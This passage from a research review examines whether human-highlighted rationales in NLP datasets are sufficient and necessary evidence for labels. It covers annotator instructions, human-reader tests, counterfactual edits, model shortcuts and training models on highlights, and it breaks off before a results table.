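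1. Delete a random 5 percent of the highlighted words and return them to the complement.
2. Calculate the normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the smaller highlight.
3. Do the same for 10 percent, 15 percent and so on, up to 100 percent.
4. Repeat the process several times with different random deletions and average the scores.
5. Plot each score against the share of words deleted.

Each curve starts at the ordinary score of the full highlight and ends at 0, because at 100 percent the highlight is empty and the complement is the complete text. The useful information is in how quickly the scores fall in between. Carton and colleagues expect four patterns:

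| Pattern | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Typical highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Falls slowly | Falls fast | Several pieces of evidence, each of them enough |
| Dependency | Falls fast | Falls slowly | Pieces of evidence that work only together |
| Brevity | Falls fast | Falls fast | A few words, all of them useful |
| Irrelevance | Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Many words, most of them useless |

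Suppose an annotator marks two insults in a comment, "idiot" and "liar", and the comment contains no other evidence. If we remove "idiot" from the highlight, "liar" is still enough to predict the label, so sufficiency stays at 1. But "idiot" is now in the complement, where it is also enough to predict the label, so comprehensiveness falls to 0. The scores change the other way when the highlight consists of two sentences that establish a date only in combination. If we remove one, the other is not enough on its own, so sufficiency falls to 0. The removed sentence is not enough on its own in the complement either, so comprehensiveness stays at 1.

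It is harder to tell a concise highlight from one padded with irrelevant words. Suppose ten words are highlighted, of which one decides the label and nine do nothing. If we delete five at random, the deciding word is deleted in half of the trials, and both scores average 0.5. If each of the ten words instead contributes a tenth of the model's confidence, deleting five also gives 0.5 on both scores. The average curves are the same straight line for both highlights. The individual trials differ, because the padded highlight always scores 0 or 1 and the concise one always scores 0.5.

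Carton and colleagues found redundancy in the three tasks with a single text: WikiAttack, SST and, above all, Movie Reviews. In MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI, which pair a text with a question, a claim and a second sentence respectively, sufficiency fell fast. Comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly for MultiRC and e-SNLI, which indicates dependency, but it fell fast for FEVER. Carton and colleagues call the FEVER result irrelevance in their discussion, but in their own table a fast fall in both scores means brevity. Brevity also makes more sense, because FEVER's annotators marked one continuous passage, while a MultiRC highlight consists of several sentences that a reader must combine.

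The highlights in Movie Reviews were the most redundant, even though the guidelines told annotators not to look for everything. This counts against a simple version of the salience claim, in which annotators stop at the first striking phrase, because their highlights would then contain little redundancy. Annotators evidently marked several phrases that each pointed to the label, and still left others unmarked. The SST result is not evidence about annotators, because an algorithm chose those words.

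MultiRC shows that people can mark sentences that answer a question only when combined, but its annotators had little choice. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the dataset's creators originally collected the marked sentences to check that each question needed more than one.

### What the instructions ask for

Annotators mark confirming evidence partly because they are asked to support a label. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that annotators are typically instructed to mark words that justify, indicate, support or determine the label, and are encouraged to keep highlights short and sufficient but not complete. The label also often comes from someone else, and Wiegreffe and Marasović write that annotators who doubt it may only be guessing at an explanation. An annotator given a review that is half praise and half complaints therefore produces a one-sided highlight, even if they noticed both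 halves equally.

The review also recommends collecting explanations for incorrect labels, mainly as training data. If annotators marked the evidence for "negative" as well as for "positive", researchers could also see how much opposing evidence an ordinary highlight leaves out.

The most direct evidence on instruction wording comes from Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. They chose 100 film review snippets from SST-2, the two-label version of SST, and 100 commonsense questions from CoS-E, all with correct and obvious labels. Screened workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each text with its label and marked the important words. Three workers marked each text under each of seven instructions. The table gives the average share of words the workers marked.

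| Instruction | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Mark words that are critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% |
| Mark parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
| Mark parts that are critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% |
| Mark parts that support it, with examples of short highlights | 36% | 33% |
| Mark parts that support it, with examples of whole phrases | 45% | 38% |
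| Mark a word if removing it would lower your confidence | 21% | 20% |

The instructions changed the amount of marked text by a factor of about two. Small differences between vague wordings had no consistent effect, and examples of short highlights did not make the highlights shorter. The question about removal made them shorter and, on SST-2, also produced the best agreement between workers, though most of the agreement results did not hold on CoS-E.

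The removal question resembles the necessity test but applies to one word at a time. In a comment with two equally clear insults, removing either one would leave a reader just as sure that the comment is an attack, so an annotator who followed the instruction literally would mark neither. The wording that produces the tidiest highlights could therefore produce the least complete ones when a text contains redundant evidence. Chiang and Lee did not run sufficiency or comprehensiveness tests, so their results don't show which instruction would score best.

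The instructions annotators receive can also change which explanation method appears to agree best with people. With the highlights from the removal question, integrated gradients had a kappa of 0.47 and a simpler gradient method had 0.42. With the highlights from the whole-phrase examples, the simpler method had the higher kappa, at 0.41 compared with 0.34 for integrated gradients.

Chiang and Lee suggest that words marked under the removal question tend to be a subset of those marked under other instructions. If so, people mark a small core of words whatever the instructions, as we would expect if they mark salient words, and a larger set of other words that depends on what the researchers asked for.

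Other teams have tried to control the quality of highlights directly. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), senior annotators scored each highlight for sufficiency and compactness and returned the weak ones for correction. They did not score comprehensiveness, which the team considered unsuitable for its task of filling in a missing word. For *PALRACE* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset, students knew while marking that they would answer questions a week later and that their bonus would depend on the results. The bonus rewarded them for marking crucial words, but not for marking every piece of evidence.

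### Disagreement between annotators

If highlights contained exactly the words that determine the label, people who agree on the label should mark the same words. Jakobsen and colleagues tested something close to this. They recruited annotators from six groups, defined by two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) and three US ethnic categories (Black, Latino and white). After exclusions, 744 people each labeled about ten texts and marked the words behind their own choice of label.

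One person from each of six groups annotated each text. Jakobsen and colleagues compared the highlights only where all six chose the same label, which happened for 209 of 480 customer reviews and similar texts, 152 of 263 film review snippets and 161 of 500 commonsense questions. The groups still marked different words. White annotators' highlights were on average more similar to everyone else's, and those of younger Black annotators were less similar, especially on sentiment. On any single text, a difference between groups is only a difference between two people, so the result rests on averages over 150 to 210 texts per dataset.

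Annotators can highlight different words without any of them being wrong. For example, one question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the agreed answer is "bus depot". One person might mark "people standing", another "a line outside", and a third both. Wiegreffe and Marasović also warn against assuming that only one explanation is correct. They add that a few workers can produce a large share of a dataset. In e-SNLI, each worker wrote 860 explanations on average, so one person's habits can appear in hundreds of highlights.

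The two studies produced different results on commonsense questions. Chiang and Lee found higher agreement there than on film reviews and suggested that common sense varies less between people than opinions about films. Jakobsen and colleagues found lower agreement and called the task highly subjective. They used Chiang and Lee's removal question for these texts, yet their annotators marked 33 percent of the words, compared with 20 percent in the earlier study, so wording alone does not determine how much people mark. The earlier study used only unambiguous commonsense questions, supplied the answers and screened its workers, and any of these choices could explain the difference.

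Some omissions come from carelessness. Chiang and Lee first recruited workers whose earlier work had an approval rate above 80 percent. About 17 percent of their highlights for the commonsense questions were empty, although the researchers had warned them that empty ones would be rejected. Other workers marked only the first word, often "the" or "a". Stricter approval requirements reduced the problem but did not remove it.

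### What psychology adds

Psychologists have studied both halves of the salience claim. In the feature-positive effect, people learn more easily from something present than from something absent. For example, they learn to tell two patterns apart faster if an additional symbol marks the correct pattern than if it marks the wrong one. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In Peter Wason's task, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover it. Many propose only triples that fit their own guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and settle on a rule that is too narrow.

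Neither kind of experiment asks people to highlight a text, so applying the results to annotators is an inference, though a reasonable one. The omissions described here also have simpler explanations. Chiang and Lee paid 8 cents per text and expected the work to take 30 to 40 seconds, so their annotators had little reason to search for a second piece of evidence. Annotators may also see no point in marking a duplicate once the label is clear.

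An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by placing a harsh and a mild insult in the same comment, varying their order and asking annotators to mark every attack. If they mostly miss the mild insult wherever it appears, salience is the better explanation. If they mostly miss whichever insult comes second, they probably stop searching once they have found enough evidence.

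## Do the marked spans decide the case for people?

An annotator who leaves evidence out may still be right about the words that are marked. The deletion scores seem to support a harsher conclusion, namely that annotators are wrong about their own reasons. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A highlight reports which words decided the annotator's label.
2. Words that decide a judgement are sufficient and necessary for it.
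3. A model given the highlight does not reach the label, or it reaches the label without the highlight.
4. Therefore the report is false.

None of the three premises holds in general.

### From a failed test to a false report

Most instructions ask annotators to mark words that support a label, often one supplied by someone else, rather than the words that decided their own judgement. For *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, annotators received sentences with a missing word, together with the correct word. The lawyer who marked passages for *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* knew that the court had found a violation and which article was at issue. Neither the annotators nor the lawyer had made a judgement of their own to explain. The benchmark's annotators were also asked to mark the words needed for the right answer based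 on "their intuition on the model decision mechanism", so their highlights are partly guesses about how a model decides.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), a paper on language models that explain human decisions, distinguishes an account that makes a choice understandable from one that tracks what produced the choice. Wang warns against mistaking certain systems for real explainers, including one that writes reasons after learning the outcome. An annotator who sees the label before marking anything is in much the same position.

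Some highlights are closer to reports of what caused the annotator's decision. Jakobsen and colleagues had people mark the words behind labels they had chosen themselves, and Chiang and Lee, in one of their instructions, asked annotators whether removing a word would lower their confidence. But annotators have already read the word when they answer, so they are guessing how they would have reacted without it.

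When evidence is redundant, the words that decide a label are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose someone reads "You are an idiot and a liar" and settles on a label at "idiot". An annotator who marks only that word accurately reports what decided the label. But the word was not necessary, because the same reader would have reached the same label from "liar".

Background knowledge causes the opposite problem. One benchmark item has a gap where "Germany" belongs and asks which country lies directly to the east of Belgium. The remaining words don't contain the answer, so they are sufficient only for a reader who knows the map, and an annotator can't highlight knowledge that isn't in the text. A weaker premise, that the words made a difference to one reader given what that reader knew, is more plausible, but deleting words from a classifier's input cannot test it.

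The third premise is often true, but it is about people, not the model. In another benchmark item, Tony plants a 4-foot tree that grows 5 feet a year, and the blank is the number of years it takes to reach 29 feet. A person can work out the answer from little more than the three measurements. On the Chinese items of this type, none of four models from BERT's generation filled the blank correctly more than 1.1 percent of the time, even when given the whole text. A highlight cannot be sufficient for a model that fails on the full text. The language models of 2026 do such sums easily, but the same problem can arise in any task that people do better than the model under test.

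The argument is much stronger for people than for the model. Suppose annotators mark the words that decided their own label, and the text contains no duplicate evidence. If other people with the same knowledge can't reach the label from the marked words alone, the highlight is a poor account of the annotators' judgement. Finding such cases requires running both deletion tests on human readers.

### Separating the causes of a mismatch

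A highlight can fail the tests on a model for four reasons:

- the test is faulty, for example because the model handles fragments badly;
- the highlight is incomplete, although the words in it are real evidence;
- the report is mistaken, because the annotator marked words that played no part in the judgement;
- the model uses other evidence, although the highlight accurately describes how people decide.

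Human readers can help tell these cases apart. Suppose one group of new readers chooses a label after seeing only the highlight, and another group chooses one after seeing only the complement. There are four possible results.

| Readers with the highlight | Readers with the complement | Likely explanation of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the label | Do not reach it | A faulty test, or a model that uses other evidence |
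| Reach the label | Reach it too | An incomplete highlight that leaves out duplicate evidence |
| Do not reach it | Do not reach it | An incomplete highlight that leaves out context |
| Do not reach it | Reach the label | A mistaken report, since the evidence lies outside the marks |

If "idiot" is marked and "liar" is not, people who see only the marked text and people who see only the rest would both call the comment an attack. If only the sentence about Tom's arrival is marked, neither group could confirm that Maria arrived on Tuesday. If an annotator marked only "cinema" in the invented review "The acting is superb and I left the cinema smiling", people who saw the rest could tell that the review is positive, but people who saw only the marked word could not.

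The result in the first row still has two possible explanations. Training the model on random fragments, as Hase and colleagues propose, would help distinguish them. If the model's predictions then match the readers' labels, the unfamiliar input probably caused its earlier failure. If it still predicts the label from the complement, it probably uses something that people do not.

The experiment needs baselines for readers, as it does for models, because readers can guess or lean towards a default answer. One group should see no text and another should see randomly chosen words.

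Tests on people have a further limit. A classifier's first run does not affect its second, but an annotator who has read the whole review can't then judge the highlighted words as if they hadn't. Tests on new readers can show that "superb" is enough for people in general, but not that "superb" rather than "smiling" persuaded this annotator. An annotator's report of what persuaded them can therefore be false even when the highlight passes both tests on other people.

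### Readers who see only part of the text

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, ran a version of the sufficiency test on readers, but with words chosen by a model instead of by people. They built the model, LimitedInk, to select a set share of a text and classify the text from that selection. They took 100 reviews from the Movie Reviews dataset that LimitedInk had classified correctly, showed crowd workers 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of a review, and asked them to guess whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, they also showed workers randomly chosen stretches of text of the same total length.

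Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden words, so workers could not infer the review's length. Each worker saw a given review only once, because someone who saw several selections from it could have pieced the text together.

Readers shown 10 percent of the text were right 61 percent of the time when LimitedInk chose the words and 63 percent of the time when the words were chosen at random. The 1,169 completed assignments of five reviews each give roughly 580 judgements per condition, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. LimitedInk's selection helped more at greater lengths. With 40 percent of the text, readers' F1 scores were 0.80 for negative and 0.81 for positive reviews, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random text. Beyond that length, accuracy levelled off.

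Readers identified the sentiment correctly 61 percent of the time from the chosen words, but they did as well with a random tenth of the review. Although 61 percent is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, it doesn't show that the chosen words convey the sentiment better than a random selection does. A random baseline therefore matters for judging any highlight. Film reviews are apparently redundant for people as well as for models.

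Human highlights in this dataset also cover about a tenth of the text, but Shen and colleagues' result doesn't show that they are insufficient for readers, because it tested LimitedInk's selections, which are a poor substitute. When LimitedInk selected half of each review, people had highlighted only about a quarter of the words it selected. It found half of the highlighted words, about as many as a random half of the text would contain. Annotators choose telling phrases, and RoBERTa classified reviews better from those phrases than from the full text. People would probably do well with them too, but this experiment did not test that.

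One of the paper's examples shows that a reader can get the right label from the wrong evidence. In a film review snippet labeled positive, a model can select "life-affirming" but omit the "not" before it. A reader who sees only the adjective will answer "positive" and be right, even though the reviewer wrote that the film was not life-affirming. A sufficiency test that records only the label would count this selection as a success. Asking readers why they chose the label would reveal the misreading.

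*An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* required human highlights to be sufficient for people. Senior annotators rated whether they could supply the missing word from the marked words alone, from 1 (unable) to 3 (definitely able). A highlight passed only if every rater gave it a 3. The team discarded any highlight that still failed after three rounds of correction.

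These highlights are sufficient for people, at least in the raters' opinion, because the team removed the ones that weren't. The benchmark is therefore a useful source of checked highlights, but it can't show how often ordinary highlights are sufficient. The raters also estimated whether they could answer without actually answering, and people may overestimate what they could have worked out once they have seen the solution. The standard was easier to meet because the highlights are long. In the English data they cover about 30 percent of the text for grammar items and 60 percent for arithmetic items, compared with the tenth that annotators marked in film reviews.

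The raters also scored compactness from 1 to 4, and a highlight needed an average of 3.6 to pass. A highlight is compact if removing any of its words would change the answer or make it hard to find. This resembles a necessity test, but like the "efficiency" score of Zhang and colleagues, it removes words from the highlight instead of from the full text. A highlight containing only "idiot" therefore passes even if the comment contains a second insult.

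### Legal experts as readers

The legal study is closer to the proposed experiment because one expert marked passages and another judged them without the rest of the text. Expert A marked passages in the facts of ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights, five on the right to a fair trial and five on respect for private and family life. Two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, selected passages from the same cases based on a classifier's predictions. Expert B then read each set of passages in isolation and decided whether it supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one.

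ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's did so in seven. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* describes Expert A's passages as "far more sufficient", although it gives counts only for the automatic methods. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events intact. The automatic selections were often fragments such as "stated that, based". Expert A's 91 passages were shorter in total than MaRC's 168 (3,959 tokens, or words and pieces of words, against 5,183), so length doesn't explain the difference.

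MaRC's passages had nevertheless done best on the model. Across the test data, their normalised sufficiency was 0.61 and their normalised comprehensiveness 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen words. Passages can therefore score well on a classifier and still leave a lawyer unable to draw the conclusion. This is the reverse of the usual mismatch, in which human highlights fail on a model, and it is a good reason not to assume that a result for one holds for the other. Failing on a lawyer does not prove that MaRC's passages are a false account of the classifier, just as failing on a model does not prove that a human highlight is a false report.

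Expert B's verdicts are weaker evidence than a blind test would give. All ten cases ended in a violation, and the guidelines asked the evaluator to read the violated article first, so Expert B never had to tell a violation from a non-violation. Expert B also judged three sets of passages for each case, and would have known more about the case with each set. Shen and colleagues had taken care to prevent this. However, the team chose cases unfamiliar to both experts, which reduces the risk that Expert B answered from memory.

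In a pilot, the experts had also judged passages one at a time. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The team dropped this measure because single passages carried very little information, though a set of them could still be informative. Legal evidence seems to work in combination, like the sentences in MultiRC, and a test that removes one passage at a time would miss this.

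Having experts read the ten cases cost thousands of euros, so the team tried three language models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, in place of Expert B. The best agreement on sufficiency was a kappa of 0.40 for Llama, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71 on 30 sets of passages. More capable models released since then might agree better. But a language model has its own memory and its own way of handling fragments, so it would need checking against people before its verdicts could be used as evidence about human readers.

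### Editing a text until the label changes

Deleting words to test necessity on people would leave them with broken sentences, as it does in a model test. Instead, someone can rewrite the text with as few changes as possible so that a different label becomes correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected thousands of such edits in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Crowd workers edited IMDb film reviews and sentence pairs of the kind used in e-SNLI, and had to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

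For sentence pairs, the edits sometimes cleanly test whether particular words are necessary. One premise describes a woman crouching on a river bank while washing dishes, and the hypothesis is "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping". The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't mention camping. When the editor deleted "while camping", the pair became an entailment. Those words were necessary for the neutral label, and an annotator following e-SNLI's rules would probably have highlighted them.

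A contradiction pair works similarly. The premise shows an athlete running on the street, and the hypothesis has a woman sitting on a white couch. Changing "is sitting on" to "owns" made the pair neutral, even though the premise still had the athlete running. Both "running" and "sitting" look necessary, because the conflict disappears if either changes. The same reasoning supports the e-SNLI annotator's choice to mark "sits" and "laying".

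Three other workers labeled each revised sentence pair, and the researchers dropped about 9 percent of the data because they could not confirm a valid revision. They checked the revised reviews themselves and rejected about 2 percent. So in most cases the edit changed the label for other readers as well as for the editor.

Reviews are harder to interpret because editors had many ways to reverse the sentiment. Some replaced "3 stars out of 10" with "8 stars out of 10". Others put quotation marks around "thriller-drama" to suggest sarcasm, or added a remark that there was no reason to keep watching past ten minutes. An insertion changes the label without altering any existing word, so it has no counterpart in a highlight. With replacements, as in the tests on models, the result depends on the new words. A review that turns negative when an editor replaces "superb" with "dreadful" might have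 stayed positive if the editor had only deleted "superb".

Two workers revised each review, and Kaushik and colleagues measured how much their edits overlapped using Jaccard similarity, the number of positions both editors changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. It averaged 25.5 percent, so two editors who each changed ten words would have about four in common. Overlap fell from 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2 percent for the longest ones.

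Redundancy would produce this low agreement. A long review can be edited in many ways to reverse its label, so few of its words need to change in every version. The low agreement may also reflect differences in how thorough the workers were, as with highlights. Either way, a single edited version doesn't identify a unique set of necessary words, and a highlight can differ from it without being wrong.

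Kaushik and colleagues mention highlights as an easier kind of feedback to collect, but they collected only edits for these texts, so we cannot compare the edited words with highlights by the same readers. That comparison would help show what highlights leave out. In the review about superb acting, an annotator can stop after marking "superb", but an editor who has to make the review negative must also change "smiling". If editors regularly had to change words that annotators had not marked, that would show, without any model, that the highlights are incomplete for people.

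Editors can also leave some of the evidence unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses cases where several features of a text matter to the label but an edit changes only a few of them. It suggests that this may be common if workers rely on simple patterns to make small edits. For example, an editor might change "superb" to "dreadful" but leave "smiling" in place. The rule against unnecessary changes encourages this, much as instructions to keep highlights short encourage annotators to stop early.

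### Eye movements

People highlight and edit a text after reading it, whereas their eye movements are recorded as they read and don't depend on what they believe about their own reasons. Wang lists gaze, information search and masking information among the kinds of evidence that could test a claim about what a person attended to.

Most comparisons so far have been between people and models. Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, compared the attention weights of neural networks with maps of human attention for Yelp reviews. But they made the human maps by asking crowd workers to mark words, so the maps are themselves highlights. A match between these maps and a model's attention doesn't show whether people mark the words they attended to while reading.

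*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) used two eye-tracking datasets, ZuCo and ETSA-II, to compare the words readers looked at with the words that had high attention weights in a sentiment classifier. With a window of four words, the overlap was about 50 percent on ZuCo and about 40 percent on ETSA-II, more than the overlap between the classifier's attention and random values. This is modest evidence that models and readers focus on some of the same words, but this study involves no highlights either.

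A study that tracked people's eyes while they chose a label, and then asked them to mark their reasons, would come closer to answering this question. But the time people spend on a word doesn't reliably show how much it influenced them. Readers tend to spend longer on long and unusual words, and they often skip short ones, including words like "not" that can reverse a sentence's meaning. A reader might spend a long time on an actor's unfamiliar name but be persuaded by a brief look at "superb".

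Gaze data are more useful for refuting an annotator's report than for confirming it. If a reader chooses "positive" before their eyes have reached the last paragraph and then highlights a phrase there, the phrase can't have decided the label. The reader may have found it while looking for support, and it could still be good evidence for the label.

### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists have good evidence that people can be sincerely wrong about why they made a choice. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review includes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. In studies of choice blindness, people choose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected. Many don't notice and go on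 to explain why they preferred it. These results count against assuming that a highlight reveals what went on in an annotator's mind, but they don't show that annotators mark the wrong words. The shoppers gave wrong reasons because they didn't think to consider the stockings' position on the table. An annotator who marks "idiot" is claiming that the word is evidence of an attack, and anyone can check that claim against the comment. The claim can be true even if the annotator was swayed by the comment's capital letters, or by having just read five other attacks.

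An annotation study could borrow the choice-blindness design. Annotators would label reviews that are half praise and half complaint. Later they would mark the evidence in the same reviews, but for some reviews the form would show the opposite of the label they had chosen. If annotators objected or marked noticeably weaker evidence, their highlights would depend at least partly on their own judgement. If they marked equally convincing words for the switched label, their highlights would follow whatever label the form showed.

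## Do models decide by other evidence than people?

A highlight can describe an annotator's judgement correctly and still fail the tests, because the model reached its prediction some other way. The model's evidence may still be good. Metzner and colleagues' models named the site of a cancer about as well without the words that specialists had marked, and the rest of a pathology report probably contains real clues to the site. Shortcuts are more worrying because they predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it, so they can stop working on texts from other sources.

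*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a classifier that detected cancer from the rulers in medical photographs. Dermatologists had included a ruler when they already suspected cancer, so the ruler predicted the diagnosis in that collection. The sentence pairs that e-SNLI is built on contain similar cues. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier can label about two thirds of the pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, although a person has to read both sentences to tell whether one follows from the other. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "sleeping" in contradictions, and the classifier learned them. An annotator might also highlight "sleeping", but would do so because it conflicts with the premise.

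Hate speech classifiers also use shortcuts. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) lists oversensitivity to words for social groups among these classifiers' known biases. For example, Balkır and colleagues' first classifier wrongly flagged most of the neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims.

### Predictions from fragments that mean nothing to people

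Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked for the shortest input that keeps a model's prediction. They repeatedly deleted the word that seemed to matter least to the model, and stopped when any further deletion would have changed the prediction. They shortened questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), questions about an image (VQA) and the hypothesis in sentence pairs (SNLI), but left the paragraph, image or premise complete.

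Often only one or two words remained. In one example, the paragraph says that Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments, and the question is what he spent it on. After the deletions, the question was just "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the original inputs and another saw the shortened ones.

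| Task | People's score on the original | People's score on the shortened input |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores and the rest are percentages of correct answers. The model was right on every shortened input, but only because the procedure never allowed its prediction to change. When workers chose between a shortened input and one with the same number of words deleted at random, they picked each about half the time.

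These results don't prove that the model used only the word "did" when it read the whole question. The procedure searches for fragments that preserve the answer, and a model's output on a one-word question may be close to arbitrary. Feng and colleagues attribute the results to the models' overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data, and a further experiment supports this explanation. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs, accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the average shortened SQuAD question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Shortened SNLI hypotheses grew only from 1.5 words to 2.2.

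Unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation for another of their examples. The paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question asks, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team. The question was still nearly normal without it, and the model gave the same answer with about 90 percent confidence. The model apparently didn't need a word that any annotator would mark as evidence.

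Carter and colleagues extended this work to image classifiers. They reduced each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten kinds of object, to 5 percent of its pixels, which they chose by a similar process of deletion. Networks trained on full photographs classified these remnants as accurately as the full photographs and were slightly more confident about them, although people could not make out anything meaningful. New networks trained on the remnants alone lost little accuracy on the remnants of photographs they had not seen. So the remnants hold patterns that recur throughout the collection, and one network's odd behaviour on damaged input can't explain the result. According to Carter and colleagues, the earlier work on text did not check this.

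One reason for caution is that the researchers chose the pixels by looking at a trained network's prediction, so the choice itself may reveal the label, much as the pattern of marking does in e-SNLI. The remnants also depended on the network that produced them. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8 percent on them. Evidently the same dataset contains many cues, and which ones a network learns depends partly on chance.

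### Training a model to use the highlights

Training a model to use the words people mark is a more direct way to test whether its own cues cause its errors. If they do, the training should improve its predictions, and most of all on new kinds of text, where shortcuts from the old data no longer help.

The usual method is explanation regularisation, of which Kamp and colleagues' attention penalty is one form. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

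$$\text{total loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \times \text{explanation loss}.$$

The classification loss is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The explanation loss is large when the words that seem important to the model differ from the highlighted ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

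If a person highlights only "superb" in "The acting is superb", and attention measures each word's importance, the ideal weights are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the model's weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, they differ from the ideal by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and the explanation loss is the average difference, 0.3. If training moves the weights to 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, the loss falls to 0.075. The model needs highlights only during training.

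### Gains on familiar kinds of text

Carton, Kanoria and Tan followed Lei and colleagues in letting one model select words and a second predict the label from them. Part of their loss penalises the first model for selecting different words than people did. The plain version of this penalty counts every word equally. The researchers suspected this was wrong, because some highlighted words are more useful than others, and tested the idea by damaging the MultiRC highlights.

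BERT was more accurate with these highlights than with the full passage until the researchers randomly dropped about 40 percent of the marked words. Adding the same number of unmarked words did much less harm. This makes sense for a task whose evidence is spread over several sentences, since losing one can remove a step the answer depends on. Extra words only distract, and a model trained on full passages has practice ignoring them. An average highlight has 52 tokens and an average passage 336, so even a highlight padded to twice its length leaves out more than two thirds of the passage. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a highlight had to keep over 90 percent of its words to give higher accuracy than the full text.

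They therefore tried four changes to the training:

- a missed marked word costs more than a wrongly included one;
- the first model selects whole sentences instead of single words;
- the second model sees the full text, with a tag on every word that says whether the first model selected it;
- training uses only those highlights from which a model can predict the correct label.

| Dataset | BERT on full texts | Plain training on highlights | Best variant |
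|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The plain method hurt performance on two of the three datasets. The best variants outperformed BERT on all three, although the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. The researchers trained 72 variants for each of the first two datasets and 36 for e-SNLI, and picking the best of so many makes the gains look larger than they are. But a regression over all the variants showed benefits on MultiRC from the heavier penalty for missed words, from whole sentences and from tags, so the gain there isn't just a result of picking the best variant. In the best MultiRC model, the penalty for missing a marked word was five times the penalty for including an unmarked one.

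The three best models all used tags. Carton, Kanoria and Tan acknowledge that a tagged model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it relies on the marked words, because it still receives every word.

The fourth change, which left out highlights that had led BERT to a wrong answer, failed. It had seemed promising because about a quarter of the MultiRC highlights were of this kind. Accuracy fell from 71.2 to 71.0 percent on MultiRC, from 91.5 to 90.6 on FEVER and from 90.1 to 88.8 on e-SNLI. The models also became worse at finding the useful highlights, which the change was supposed to help them learn. Carton, Kanoria and Tan suspect that too little training data remained. The change may also have removed highlights the models could have learned from. BERT got most of those MultiRC questions wrong even with the full passage, so many of the discarded highlights probably belonged to hard questions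 and were not bad annotations.

In one FEVER example, the best model selected better evidence than the annotator marked but still got the answer wrong. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator did not highlight a sentence saying that the company has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The model selected that sentence but failed to combine the evidence and predicted "supports".

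### New kinds of text

These gains alone are weak evidence about shortcuts, because the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, and a shortcut works equally well on both. *ER-Test* (2022) also tested models on texts from other sources. It trained them on SST film snippets and their highlights. On other SST snippets, they did about as well as models trained without the highlights. On unseen reviews from Amazon, Yelp and the Movies dataset, most of them did significantly better.

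We would expect this if the highlights had steered the models away from shortcuts. But the experimenters got similar results, sometimes better ones, when they replaced the highlights with general lists of positive and negative words. So the benefit may come from learning which words express sentiment, not from anything particular to the annotated texts.

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether such models rely more on the highlighted words. They trained a relative of RoBERTa on SST, 15 times per condition, and guided it with the attention weights in its top layer. In a separate condition, they pushed the explanation loss nearly to its minimum using attention rollout, which tracks attention through all the layers. The table shows average F1 scores.

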